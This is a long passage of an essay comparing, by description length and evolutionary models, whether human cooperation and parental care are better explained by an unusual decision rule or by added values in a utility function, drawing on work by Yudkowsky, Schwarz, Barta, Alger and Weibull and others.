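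Timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory, takes account of correlated reasoning. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky bases it on what he calls a "simple extension" of causal decision networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects that include the agent's choice. The extended networks also represent uncertainty about computations that give correlated results, and the decision-maker as one of these computations.

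A program written this way contains the causal machinery and some more besides. If the restricted-rule explanation uses such an extension and the added-value explanation starts from the same causal core, the exponent in the prior odds is roughly

K(P, S) − K(C, S+T) ≈ bits for the extension − bits for the utility term.

So the restricted rule is shorter only if the extension takes fewer bits than the term it replaces.

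For functional decision theory, nobody could count those bits from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. As Schwarz explains in his 2018 review, an agent using it must suppose that a mathematical function gives an output that it doesn't in fact give. The paper leaves open how to calculate probabilities under such an impossible supposition, and Schwarz lists several problems that a full theory would have to solve:

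- When mathematicians suppose something false, they accept whatever follows from it, including contradictions. If the agent did the same, every outcome would follow from every false supposition, and she couldn't compare her options.
- The revised probabilities may break the ordinary laws of probability, since the agent would be certain of arithmetic and also certain of something that contradicts it.
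- If the function's output for one problem were different, its outputs for other problems might or might not stay the same. Some advice depends on which.

Each solution would take bits to state. Schwarz also wonders why the agent doesn't simply suppose that she is the kind of person who chooses a certain act in this situation. That supposition could be true, so it would avoid the trouble with impossible suppositions, and it might be simpler to program.

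### One rule for many values

Barta's strongest argument is that one decision rule can replace many values. He objects to utility functions "peppered with numerous terminal values", such as honour, gratitude and loyalty to an accomplice. He prefers to assume that people have few values and a rule that counts non-causal benefits.

Barta shows how far such a rule reaches with an example that draws on Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*. Choosing a flavour of ice cream becomes a moral problem if eating your favourite would shorten somebody's life. On his account, an ideal agent recognises that if she eats it anyway, others in her position will probably do the same. Suppose she is as likely to be the victim of such a choice as to make it, and that losing part of her life would be a million times as bad as having her second-favourite flavour. She then gives up her favourite for selfish reasons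 if κ is above one in a million. The same rule can lead her to keep silent about an accomplice or pay the driver who rescued her.

Another LessWrong post, *preferences:decision theory :: data:code*, compares an agent's preferences to the data in a program and its decision theory to the code, which is a useful way to think about this saving. The post calls the division between them an "arbitrary but useful distinction" and concludes that anyone choosing a decision algorithm might as well choose preferences.

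As programmers know, whether a table or a formula is shorter depends on the number of cases. They usually find it easiest to list three special cases in a table, but they look for a formula when there are three thousand. The formula is longer at the start, but new cases don't lengthen it unless they are exceptions.

To illustrate the comparison with invented numbers, suppose each separate value takes 20 bits, the rule takes 100 bits, and each exception to the rule takes another 20. Eight values then take 160 bits.

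| Exceptions to the rule | Eight values | Rule and exceptions | Prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 bits | 100 bits | 2⁶⁰ to 1 for the rule |
| 2 | 160 bits | 140 bits | about a million to 1 for the rule |
| 3 | 160 bits | 160 bits | even |
| 4 | 160 bits | 180 bits | about a million to 1 for the values |

The rule therefore has the shorter description only if it has at most two exceptions. More generally, it has to replace at least six more values than it has exceptions. If a person shows only four of these values, describing them takes 80 bits, which is less than the rule takes even with no exceptions.

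The eight values may also take fewer than 160 bits to describe. Honour, gratitude and loyalty all refer to other people and to what they have done for the agent, so their descriptions can share parts. If the first value takes 20 bits and each of the others only 10, the total is 90 bits, and the rule again has the longer description. The prior depends on the shortest program for all eight values together, even though Barta's English names make them look like separate assumptions.

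People's behaviour also seems to include many exceptions. A man who feeds a stray cat isn't acting on any correlation between his choices and the cat's, and he will never be in the cat's position. To explain why he feeds it, a defender of the rule would have to add something about cats. That addition is itself an added value, so the defender can no longer say that the man values only his own benefit.

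Other exceptions arise when the rule recommends something that people may not do. In one of Schwarz's cases, a man can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because a person who wouldn't pay would probably not have been blackmailed. In another, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather live miserably than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and used functional decision theory. The theory recommends having children, because if it recommended against it, he would probably never have been born. If real people pay the dollar and stay childless, an account of them that uses this rule needs an exception for each case.

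### Changing the desires instead

Schwarz accepts that agents who would refuse to pay a blackmailer, or who cooperate with a twin, can have an advantage. But he thinks one can get such agents without a new decision theory, by changing what they want: "The trick is to tweak the agents' utility function."

In Schwarz's version of the twin case, Twinky and her clone each serve one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten years. Schwarz says that silence becomes the dominant option if Twinky cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own. In the blackmail case, he makes the victim, Donald, so proud that he would rather bring the blackmailer down with him than submit.

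Giving the clone's sentence a weight of exactly 1 would shorten the altruist's program in the toy language from ten symbols to eight, because the weight would not need to be written down. But silence is then only weakly dominant. If the clone stays silent, the two serve two years in total if Twinky also stays silent, and ten if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is ten years whatever Twinky does. With a weight of 0.9 and a clone who is certain to confess, silence is as bad for Twinky as ten years in prison and confessing is only as bad as 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5 years, so she confesses. If she expects the clone to stay silent, any weight above 1/9 is enough to make her stay silent too. A rough weight is therefore enough only among people who expect cooperation.

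Barta could object that Schwarz needs one new desire for Twinky and another for Donald, but this objection works only if the added values are many and narrow. Concern for others, for example, also covers the accomplice, the child and the person whose life the ice cream would shorten. If concern for others, pride and a dislike of breaking promises take 20 bits each, together they take 60 bits, less than the 100-bit rule.

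Schwarz discusses what sort of agent to build, not which description is shorter. For a world like ours, he would build a causal reasoner who cares what happens to others. This agent would still take both sums in the puzzle of the predictor and the transparent box, but he doesn't mind because such situations practically never arise.

The same reasoning applies to description length. If the data contain no predictors, a rule that handles predictors correctly doesn't shorten the second part of a two-part message. Barta's case of an all-knowing rescuer who asks for one cent therefore gives the rule no advantage in describing actual people. Schwarz concedes that purely selfish agents might do better over their lifetimes with functional decision theory, but he isn't persuaded by this that its advice is right.

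### Does a constraint count as a second kind of thing?

Another commenter had proposed treating promises as constraints, a second kind of entity beside utilities. Perplexed thought it more economical to do without constraints. He also asked how one would discover a person's constraints. Economists infer utilities from choices by "revealed preference", and he doubted that anyone could construct a matching "revealed constraint" method.

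A simplicity prior penalises a second kind of entity only once, for the bits that define it. After that, a constraint may even take fewer bits than a utility term, since "never break a promise" contains no number, while a dislike of breaking promises needs a weight. But if a man breaks his word only for more than $10,000, the constraint has to include that threshold, and the number takes as many bits there as it would in a utility function. Perplexed's view is then shorter by the length of the definition of a constraint, which may be only a few bits.

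His complaint is also weaker against Barta's theory than against the other commenter's. Every agent in the comparison has both a decision rule and a utility function, so replacing one rule with another adds no new kind of entity. A theory can be short and still hard to test, so whether we can measure a constraint or a utility term from choices is a separate question.

### Charging for running time

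These counts don't include how long an agent takes to decide. Levin's measure Kt does, and it adds 30 bits for a program that runs for 2³⁰ steps, about a billion. A rule that simulates other minds might well take that long.

In the earlier example, the rule with two exceptions takes 140 bits and the eight values take 160. If the rule runs for 2³⁰ steps, its score rises to 170 bits. If an agent with the eight values can look them up in almost no time, her score stays near 160, so the prior now favours the values by about ten bits instead of favouring the rule by 20. If she takes 2¹⁰ steps to weigh her values, her score is also 170 bits, and the two explanations tie.

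An example from a commenter in the 2010 thread shows why speed matters. He said that the way one represents a computation is not neutral, because division is much more complicated in Roman numerals than in Arabic ones. He was arguing that utility functions suit machines better than people, whose brains don't work that way. A number is often only a few symbols longer in Roman numerals, but dividing with it takes far more work, and a measure of length alone would miss most of that difference.

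The penalty for running time doesn't always favour added values. An altruist may also have to simulate the other player, since in games with a bonus for joint cooperation her best act depends on what he will do. If she and the policy-level reasoner each simulate him once, their penalties are nearly the same. If the policy-level reasoner has to simulate him twice, once for each policy she considers, her running time doubles, which adds only one bit to her penalty. The Kantian in the toy language doesn't simulate anybody, so the penalty makes her even simpler relative to the altruist.

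Simulation can also require extra code. If each player simulates the other, the simulations contain further simulations, and neither player reaches a decision unless the program has a way to stop. A stopping rule such as "assume cooperation after three levels" takes only a few bits but may give poor predictions.

### When the difference survives a change of language

If translating between two languages takes at most 50 bits in either direction, switching languages can change the difference in length between two explanations by as much as 100 bits, 50 for each. That could reverse any of the gaps of 10, 20 or 24 bits above.

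The hitchhiker's payment alone can't establish a reliable difference in description length between an added value and a different decision rule. One utility term or one extension of the causal rule could produce the payment, and either could be a built-in command in the description language. The same is true of a single act of parental care.

A larger gap needs a long and varied record of behaviour. Suppose that describing a person's conduct takes forty separate values at 20 bits each, and that the 100-bit rule reproduces it with five exceptions, also at 20 bits each. The values then take 800 bits and the rule with its exceptions takes 200. A language could cancel this 600-bit gap only if most of those values were built into it. Choosing such a language would mean assuming the values without counting their bits, and translating from it would take hundreds of bits.

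Even this 600-bit gap exists only when the rule is compared with a list of separate values. If any utility function is allowed, the wrapper can be used to define a single value, that of doing what the rule and its exceptions prescribe. With a 60-bit wrapper, describing this value takes 260 bits, which reduces the gap to 60 bits.

The values can't build up as large a lead. If the rule explained nothing, one could add all forty values to it as exceptions, and the total would be 900 bits instead of 800. The values would then lead by the 100 bits wasted on the rule, which a change of language could just barely erase. In this example, then, only the rule can gain a lead that survives a change of language, and only if it already predicts most new kinds of conduct.

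## Does assuming natural selection make a restriction on decision theories cost nothing?

The comparisons so far have counted the bits needed to specify every part of the decision rule in the restricted-rule explanation. In the second footnote of *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, Barta argues that the restriction itself adds no bits, because it follows from natural selection, which both explanations must assume anyway. A utility term for children would still need extra bits to specify.

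### What the assumption of selection implies

Barta is right that whatever follows from a shared assumption adds no length. Let E be an account of natural selection and of the conditions our ancestors lived in, and let K(D | E) be the number of bits needed to specify an agent's design D once we have the shortest program for E. The chain rule for description length, which earlier gave the length of a pair, gives

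K(E, D) = K(E) + K(D | E), to within a constant.

Both theories of parental care need E, so K(E) appears in both totals and cancels. Barta was therefore right to tell Perplexed that Hamilton's rule adds the same complexity to both explanations. If a short program can compute D from E, then K(D | E) is small.

But E implies only that parents use some decision theory that survived selection, not which one. Describing a set can take far fewer bits than describing a typical member of it. For example, "all strings of 100 binary digits" is a short description, but nearly every string in that set takes about 100 bits to describe. *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) uses this standard result in a proof. If 64 decision theories would have survived and E doesn't favour any of them, specifying the one that parents use takes another six bits.

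Perplexed asked which decision theory evolution had installed, which was a request for those bits, and Barta answered by describing a class of theories. Another reader of the post complained that Barta had not even listed the decision theories likely to survive.

Barta could try to specify a member briefly, as "the fittest decision rule for a selfish agent in these conditions". If E contains enough detail to calculate fitness, a short program can search the possible rules and print the fittest, since K ignores running time. But "the fittest utility function for a causal reasoner in these conditions" is just as short. Either description may also pick out a design that nobody has, because evolution need not find perfect solutions, only ones that are hard to improve on, as Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) note in *Information, evolution and utility*.

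### The same restriction on utility functions

Barta's theory 2b limits selfish parents to decision theories that could survive natural selection. A parallel theory could instead assume that parents use causal decision theory and limit them to utility functions that could survive natural selection. This restriction is as short as Barta's and follows from E in the same way. Causal reasoners who didn't value their children would neglect them and leave few descendants. So E and causal decision theory together imply some utility term that makes parents care for their children, just as E and a selfish utility function together imply some unusual decision rule.

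A commenter in the 2010 thread made this objection, arguing that a term for children is not an assumption because having one is an evolutionary advantage. Barta replied that the advantage comes from any cognitive system that makes parents care for their children even when this leaves the parents worse off. He said that neither the caring nor the feeling of love shows whether the cause is a utility term or a decision theory. He is right, but his reply also undermines his own footnote. Natural selection acts on what parents do, so E implies only that parents have some combination of decision rule and utility function that produces enough care.

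To compare the two explanations fairly, we can apply the chain rule to each pair:

K(P, S | E) = K(S | E) + K(P | S, E)

K(C, S+T | E) = K(C | E) + K(S+T | C, E)

Suppose the selfish utility function S takes 20 bits, and specifying which surviving rule goes with it takes another 46, for a total of 66. Suppose the causal rule C takes 40 bits, and specifying the surviving utility function takes another 30, for a total of 70. The restricted-rule explanation is then four bits shorter.

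Barta's footnote in effect sets the 46 bits to zero but keeps the 30, which increases the decision-theory explanation's lead from four bits to 50. An opponent could instead set the 30 bits to zero and keep the 46. The added-value explanation would then lead by 26 bits, with a total of 40 against 66.

### Where the missing content goes

A defender of Barta might reply that the selfish utility function stays simple whatever selection does, because it never mentions children. That is true, but the decision rule then has to supply what the utility function leaves out. A program that runs a pair of rule and utility function produces the agent's policy π, so

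K(pair | E) ≥ K(π | E) − *c*,

where *c* is the length of the code that runs the pair. Suppose it takes 55 bits, given E, to specify which children a mother feeds, how much she gives up for them and when she stops. If her utility function takes 20 bits, her decision rule must contain at least 35 more, apart from the constant. Moving information out of the utility function doesn't remove it from the design.

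Barta's account of how parents decide suggests that this information would be in a feeling such as love. He told Perplexed that such a feeling psychologically drives the parent's decision. Love for a child singles out that child and varies in strength, much as a utility term does. If the surviving decision theory works through such a feeling, the feeling contains the information about children, and Barta has only classified that feeling as part of the rule. One reader suggested that the obvious candidate for a surviving decision theory is one that builds honour, reciprocity and care for family into its utility function, which is Perplexed's theory.

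### How survival changes the odds

Selection does provide evidence about designs. By Bayes' rule,

P(design | survival) ∝ P(design arises) × P(survival | design).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", because dividing by the overall probability of survival changes every design's probability by the same factor. For two designs A and B, the odds after selection are therefore

[P(A arises) / P(B arises)] × [P(survival | A) / P(survival | B)].

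If both designs survive equally well, the second ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Suppose for now that each extra bit of description halves the probability that a design arises. With the invented lengths above, a selfish causal reasoner takes 40 + 20 = 60 bits. Suppose also that this design never survives and the other two always do.

| Design | Bits | Relative weight before selection | Relative weight after selection |
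|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish causal reasoner (C, S) | 60 | 1,024 | 0 |
| Selfish policy-level reasoner (P, S) | 66 | 16 | 16 |
| Causal reasoner who values children (C, S+T) | 70 | 1 | 1 |

Selection removes the simplest design, which had about 98% of the weight, but leaves the odds between the other two at 16 to 1. Barta's rescuer, Omega, has the same effect on travellers in the desert. Omega rescues anyone who will pay, whether because he likes Omega, enjoys paying or chooses by policy, so being rescued is equally strong evidence for all three.

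A weaker filter may not even eliminate all selfish causal reasoners. If one in a thousand survived, the survivors would have a weight of 1.024, slightly more than that of the causal reasoners who value children.

Small differences in survival compound over many generations. Suppose the causal reasoner who values children leaves 1% more descendants per generation than the policy-level reasoner. Over 300 generations, this multiplies the odds in her favour by 1.01³⁰⁰, or about 20. The policy-level reasoner started with a lead of 16 to 1, so the odds become about 5 to 4 in favour of the added value.

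A 1% fitness advantage amounts to log₂ 1.01, or about 0.0144 bits, per generation. It cancels a four-bit lead in description length in 279 generations, which is about 7,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years. Even a 100-bit lead would disappear in just under 7,000 generations. A difference in description length therefore matters over the long run only if the designs have almost equal fitness.

Two designs that produce the same conduct can still differ in fitness if one needs more brainpower. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that human brains use an unusual amount of energy and that infants' large heads make childbirth more dangerous. A mother who decides by simulating other minds may need more food than one who only gives weight to her child's welfare. If so, selection would penalise computation, as Levin's measure Kt does, but it would do so in every generation.

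### Do simple designs arise more often?

The table assumed that shorter designs arise more often. A simplicity prior describes how an observer should distribute belief among hypotheses, but how often a design arises depends on genes, mutation and the growth of the body, so the two may differ. An observer who knows how often each design arises should use those frequencies instead of a general preference for short descriptions.

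There is some reason to expect rough agreement. Barta's post says a decision theory is "lossily stored" by a gene and some apparatus for decompressing it. If genes are like a program and growth is like running it, a random change to the genes is like a random change to the program.

Johnston, Dingle and colleagues explain the consequence with monkeys at typewriters in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (2022). A monkey typing at random on a keyboard with M keys has a probability of 1/M¹⁰⁰⁰ of producing a given 1,000-character text. But if a computer runs the typing as a program, the monkey can produce "01" repeated 500 times by typing a 21-character instruction to print it, which has a probability of 1/M²¹.

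A genome is not a universal computer, so Solomonoff's and Levin's theorems do not apply to it directly. Dingle and colleagues derived a weaker result for a broad class of systems that turn inputs into outputs. The probability that a random input produces the output *x* is at most about

2^(−*a*K̃(*x*) − *b*),

where K̃ is an estimate of description length, usually from a compression program, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the system. The system must itself be simple to describe and have many more inputs than outputs, among other conditions. In their test on RNA molecules 55 letters long, fewer than 0.1% of the possible folded shapes accounted for half of all sequences. But a system that multiplied its inputs by a large table of random numbers favoured some outputs without favouring simple ones, because the table contained more information than the inputs.

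Johnston and colleagues tested whether this tendency affects evolution. They simulated populations of 100 genomes. Each genome specified a set of square tiles and which edges stick together, and the tiles then assembled into a shape. Shapes made of 16 tiles had the highest fitness, and all 13,079,255 of them were equally fit. Only 17 of these, just over one in a million, had the rotational symmetry of a square, yet they made up about 30% of the shapes that took over a population. Selection explains why the shapes had 16 tiles but not why so many were symmetrical. Symmetrical shapes need fewer kinds of edge, so more genomes produce them and random mutation produces them more often. They also found a similar preference for simple structures in databases of natural proteins and RNA.

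A strong bias in which designs arise can outweigh a difference in fitness. Suppose one design arises in one birth in 2¹⁰ and a fitter rival in one birth in 2³⁰. In a population with 1,000 births per generation, the first appears about once a generation, but the second takes about a million generations to appear. By then the whole population may have the first design.

It is much harder to say whether this applies to ways of deciding. The bias also appears in biologist Richard Dawkins's "biomorphs", branching figures that a computer grows from a few numerical genes. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports that result, but acknowledges that clear evidence will be harder to get for the growth of bodies than for molecules. Johnston and colleagues add that the bias may be weak for complex traits that depend on many genes. The strength of a parent's affection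 may well be such a trait.

A more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as the output. If it is the parent's conduct, the two explanations have the same output, so a bias towards simple outputs cannot favour either. The bias can favour one only if the output is the organisation of the brain, which nobody can yet describe well enough to compress. The size of the effect is also uncertain because it depends on the constant *a*, which is usually within a factor of ten of 1. A four-bit difference changes the upper bound by a factor of 16 if *a* is 1, but only by a factor of 2 if *a* is 1/4. Since the formula gives only an upper bound, a simple output may still be rare.

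Hernández-Orozco, Kiani and Zenil (2018), in *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution*, found that simulated evolution reached its targets faster when mutations followed a distribution weighted towards simplicity. They built this distribution into the simulation, so the result suggests that it would be useful but isn't evidence that real mutations follow it.

The limited size of the genome is another reason to expect compact designs. The human genome has about three billion letters, each with four possible values, so it holds at most about six billion bits. This is far too few to list every connection in a brain, so genes must encode general rules for growing one. Neuroscientists call this limit the genomic bottleneck. But the genome has plenty of room for either a 66-bit design or a 70-bit one, so the bottleneck alone is not enough to favour either.

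### Why evolution would build in utilities

Economists have asked why animals should have utility functions, since genes could prescribe an act for every situation. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, studies an individual who repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. An individual whose utility comes from the expected rate of producing offspring can adapt quickly to whatever payoffs she faces. She can do as well as evolution allows with a simple rule of thumb and no beliefs about probabilities. Robson also argues that any rule that does this well for all possible payoffs must have the same utility function implicit in its choices.

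This result supports the idea that selection produces agents with utilities, but it doesn't show that their brains contain a separate utility function. "Implicit" here means only that one can infer the function from their choices. Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson's evolutionary accounts neglect other evolutionary work whose ideas lead to a different picture of human behaviour.

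If evolutionary success depends on producing offspring, it is puzzling that people also value food and sex for their own sake. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) explains this by a difference in information. A long evolutionary history has established that food is good for the individual, while she knows local facts, such as where the food is. A taste for food gives her the information from that history, and she can then use her local knowledge.

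Samuelson and Swinkels model this idea. An agent can accept or reject an option, such as eating a piece of food. He reproduces with probability *p* if he accepts and *q* if he rejects. He gets a utility of 1 from reproducing and *y* from eating itself. He estimates *p* and *q* from what he observes, but has to interpret all his observations in the same way, however reliable they are. He accepts if *y* plus his estimate of *p* − *q* is above zero.

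If his estimates are correct, the best value of *y* is zero, and he should care only about reproducing. If he makes mistakes, the best *y* makes him indifferent exactly when accepting and rejecting are equally good on average across the cases that would give him those estimates.

In one example, the probability *p* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent observes it exactly. The other probability, *q*, is always 1/3, but he observes only random noise spread evenly between 0 and 1. When *p* and *q* look equal to him, *p* is really 1/6 higher on average, so he rejects the food too often. When *p* looks 1/3 lower than *q*, the two are equal on average, so the best taste for food, *y*, is 1/3. He reproduces with probability 0.5 with no taste for food, about 0.525 with the best taste, and about 0.556 with perfect information.

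Evolution could instead have given the agent better beliefs, but Samuelson and Swinkels think this is much harder. Mutations can easily make some agents like carrots a little more than others, and selection will favour whichever taste works best. Building in knowledge of what vitamin A does for the body would require a far more complicated series of changes.

They compare values with beliefs, not with decision rules. But the comparison matters for Barta's theory, because a rule that takes account of correlated choices needs an estimate of the correlation κ. In the donation game, a player can give up 1 so that the other gets 3. Suppose a selfish evidential reasoner's κ is really 1/2. Cooperating then makes her better off by 3 × 1/2 − 1 = 0.5 on average. If she thinks κ is only 0.2, she expects cooperating to make her worse off by 0.4, so she defects. She would cooperate if she also valued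 helping at 0.5. A causal reasoner would have to value it at more than 1, because he gives the correlation no weight.

An agent can therefore combine a decision rule that partly accounts for correlations with a utility term that makes up the shortfall. Samuelson and Swinkels similarly argue that an agent needs no separate utility for courtship if it likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it. A prior over designs has to include such mixtures, which Barta's pairs of theories leave out.

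The utility functions that evolution favours in this model can also be complicated. Suppose our ancestors could judge the dangers of a hunt fairly well but often underestimated the risk of famine. A strong taste for steak would send them on hunts that were too dangerous, while a weak one would let them pass up a steak in front of them. The best utility function may combine a moderate taste for steak with displeasure at leaving an available one uneaten. Samuelson and Swinkels show that such an extra term is needed unless the agent's errors match in the two situations. Similarly, parents may find it harder to ignore a crying child in the room than one they only hear about. A realistic utility term for children could therefore take many more bits than "my welfare plus half of my child's".

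Other constraints keep utility functions short. The lecture notes *Recent Developments in Evolution* suggest that limits on what an individual can calculate in time, or on what genes can encode, may make a utility function simpler than the goal it serves.

### The length of the change

Mutations alter existing designs rather than creating each one from scratch, so how often a new design arises depends partly on how much it differs from an older one.

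Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues (2025), in *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, tested a formula for this. The probability that a mutation turns a form *x* into a form *y* is at most about

2^(−*a*K̃(*y* | *x*) − *b*),

where K̃(*y* | *x*) estimates the extra information needed to describe *y* given *x*. A complicated form can be a likely result of mutation if it closely resembles the form before it. For instance, "abbabbabb" takes little extra information given "abb", because it repeats it three times.

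The prediction that changes requiring more information are rarer held for 92% of the starting points in a model of how seals' teeth develop, but for only 49% in a simplified model of protein folding. The formula also applies only to shapes and patterns, since quantities such as height have no meaningful compressed length. It therefore applies better to the layout of a decision process than to the size of the weight an agent gives a child's welfare.

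The length of the change from the ancestor's design can reverse which explanation is more probable. Suppose the ancestor was the 60-bit selfish causal reasoner in the table. Adding a term for children takes ten bits, while replacing the causal rule with a policy-level rule that shares no code with it takes 46. The odds then become 2³⁶ to 1, or about 69 billion to 1, for the added value, instead of the table's 16 to 1 for the policy-level reasoner. But if the policy-level rule extends the causal one, as Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory does, the change may take as few as six bits, which would return the odds to 16 to 1 for the policy-level reasoner.

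Selection also produces a change more easily if part of it is useful on its own. If each bit halves a change's probability, a 46-bit change that has to happen all at once takes about 70 trillion attempts on average. If it consists of two 23-bit changes and the first is already useful, selection can spread the first before the second occurs, and the total is only about 17 million attempts. A taste or an affection can grow in small steps that each help a little, whereas half of a procedure for comparing policies may do nothing. A defender of the restricted rule could answer that the weight an agent gives to correlated choices can also grow gradually, as κ does in *homo moralis*'s utility function, but this requires an ancestor who already had some way of giving them weight.

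Barta acknowledged part of this in the thread. He said that the first parent to care for its young in a species that doesn't must do so because of a random change in its psychology, not in response to benefits it doesn't cause. He counted this mutation as part of the filter. But a filter acts only on designs that have already arisen, so it can't explain whether the mutation altered a utility function or a decision rule. He also conceded that caring for children improves fitness only from certain starting designs, which other species may never reach.

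Nobody knows how our ancestors made decisions before parental care evolved. If they followed something like Robson's rule of thumb, with no beliefs about probabilities, they used neither causal nor policy-level reasoning. The causal rule would also have been a later addition, and its length would count against the added-value explanation. But if parents still use such a rule of thumb, a new source of reward, such as a child's smile, might be enough to make them care for their children without either kind of reasoning.

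## Which of the two does selection favour in evolutionary models?

Economists study selection by modelling a population of decision-makers, letting the successful ones multiply and working out which kinds remain. Most of their models vary what people want and assume that everyone follows causal decision theory. A few instead vary how people decide and assume that everyone wants only their own payoff.

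### The indirect evolutionary approach

In ordinary evolutionary game theory, an animal inherits an act, such as "cooperate". In the indirect evolutionary approach, which the economists Güth and Yaari pioneered in 1992, the animal inherits a utility function. It maximises this function, but its number of descendants depends on its material payoff. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* uses this approach to study when selection favours altruism or spite, which means intrinsically valuing reductions in others' fitness.

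In the donation game, a player who gives half weight to the other player's payoff will give up 1 so that a selfish partner gets 3. By her own values she gains −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5, but selection acts only on her own payoff, which is −1.

In *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, Güth (1995) applied the approach to retaliation. People often harm someone who has harmed them, even when this cannot undo the damage. Güth argued that mutants with an incentive to retaliate can nevertheless reproduce more successfully.

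### Hidden preferences and random partners

If a large population meets in random pairs and nobody can tell what a partner wants, everyone faces the same mixture of partners. A selfish causal reasoner who knows that mixture picks the act with the highest material payoff against it, so nobody can earn more than she does, whatever they value and however they decide. For example, if 80% of partners cooperate in the donation game, a cooperator earns 0.8 × 3 − 1 = 1.4 on average and a defector earns 2.4.

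Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) proved a general result of this kind for games with finitely many acts. As Alger and Weibull summarise it, if preferences are hidden and matching is random, evolution leads to a symmetric Nash equilibrium of the game with material payoffs. In the donation game, that means everyone defects.

Selection need not make everyone selfish, however. An altruist who gives others a weight of 0.2 also defects in this game, so selection cannot remove her. Selection could remove her if she also played a game in which giving up 1 gives the other player 6, because she would cooperate in that game. *Smart Transformations* (2015) therefore studies selection across a class of games, comparing general ways of turning material payoffs into subjective ones.

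The selfish causal reasoner loses her guarantee if her partners behave differently from the partners that other types face. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) describes how this can happen when a person's preferences change how others treat her, or when people with similar preferences tend to meet.

### Visible preferences

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) showed in *What to maximize if you must* that selection rarely favours purely selfish preferences when other players can see them. A bias in a player's preferences affects her payoff directly, because she no longer does what is materially best for her, and indirectly, because other players respond to the bias.

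In the earlier example, two selfish fishers each choose an effort of 4 and catch 16. If one of them visibly overrates the return on each unit of effort by 0.3, she raises her effort to 4.2. Her neighbour expects this and cuts his to 3.9, so her catch rises to 16.38. If he had stayed at 4, her catch would have fallen to 15.96.

The direct loss is small because she was already at her best effort, and a slight departure from an optimum barely lowers her payoff. The neighbour's response can affect her payoff more. Heifetz and colleagues prove that in almost every game with continuous choices, and for almost every kind of bias, some positive or negative amount of the bias benefits the player. If types with higher payoffs multiply, the population cannot settle at pure selfishness.

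The bias that survives selection need not be altruistic. Overconfidence and spite increase a fisher's catch, while altruism makes her hold back and lets her neighbour take more. If both fishers evolve, the formula that Heifetz and colleagues give for a closely related family of games suggests a bias of 2.4. Each fisher then chooses an effort of 4.8 and catches about 11.5, less than each would catch if both were selfish.

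Altruism does better when effort by one person encourages effort by the other. Suppose two partners in a project each get a payoff equal to their own effort times (12 + half the partner's effort − their own effort). If both are selfish, each chooses an effort of 8 and gets 64. If one of them visibly gives the other's payoff a weight of 0.2, the altruist's effort rises to about 8.4 and the selfish partner's to about 8.1, and the altruist gets about 64.3.

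The proof does not cover all-or-nothing choices. In the donation game, slight altruism changes nobody's choice, so it has no indirect effect. A mutant can still do better than selfish players if she can recognise her own kind and wants to cooperate with them and defect against everyone else. The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker also responds to visible preferences, since he rescues a traveller whose face shows that he dislikes breaking promises.

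Heifetz and colleagues found that, in a game with a single equilibrium, biases persist even when players observe one another's preferences with a bounded error. They could not prove this for games in general, because a game with hidden information often has many equilibria and the effect of a bias can depend on which one the players reach.

### Like meeting like

Alger and Weibull kept preferences hidden but allowed similar people to meet more often than they would by chance. Their model has a large resident population of one type and a few mutants of another. Pairs play a symmetric game, and each player knows how common the two types are but not her partner's type. The index of assortativity, σ (sigma), is the chance that a mutant meets another mutant when mutants are very rare. With random matching, σ is zero.

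They call a type stable against a mutant type if it earns more than the mutant in every equilibrium when mutants are rare enough. *Homo moralis* gives weight κ to what she would get if the other player acted as she does. Their theorem is that a population of *homo moralis* with κ = σ is stable against every type that behaves differently, if its members have only one best reply to their own behaviour. *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* later corrected a flaw in the theorem.

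The argument is short:

- Residents all do *x*. Since mutants are rare, a resident earns almost exactly π(*x*, *x*).
- A mutant who does *y* meets another mutant with probability σ and a resident otherwise, so she earns σπ(*y*, *y*) + (1 − σ)π(*y*, *x*).
- The mutant's payoff is exactly what *homo moralis* maximises when κ = σ. She chose *x*, so no *y* gives a higher value, and the value at *x* is π(*x*, *x*).

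In the donation game with σ = 1/2, cooperative residents earn 2. A rare defector earns 3 from residents but meets another defector half the time, so she averages 1.5 and dies out. With σ = 1/4 she averages 2.25 and spreads.

Alger and Weibull say that selfish people lose out whenever payoffs depend on the other player's act and σ is positive. This claim is too strong for the donation game. If σ is 0.2, *homo moralis* with κ = 0.2 defects, as selfish people do, so both earn the same.

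The theorem cannot show that selection favours *homo moralis* over types that behave the same way. Alger and Weibull acknowledge that if enough types are possible, no type is stable against all others, because some mutant will always make the same choice and earn the same payoff. Some of their types are wrappers, such as one that loses utility only when it departs from a particular strategy. A selfish evidential reasoner who believes that her partner will match her choice with probability σ also does as well as *homo moralis*.

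However, that belief may be inaccurate. Suppose that σ is 1/4 and every resident is a selfish evidential reasoner. They all reason alike, so each could correctly conclude that her partner will almost certainly choose as she does. They would then all cooperate, and rare defectors would earn 2.25 while the residents earned 2. To resist the defectors, residents must act as if the correlation were 1/4, although their choices are almost perfectly correlated. A gene for *homo moralis* can set her degree of morality at 1/4 without giving her a false belief.

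Participants in online discussions of decision theory have similarly asked how much correlation an agent's decision theory should assume if the agent often has to play Prisoner's Dilemmas against mutated copies of itself. In Alger and Weibull's model, the amount that succeeds depends on how often mutants meet one another, which may differ from how similarly two residents reason.

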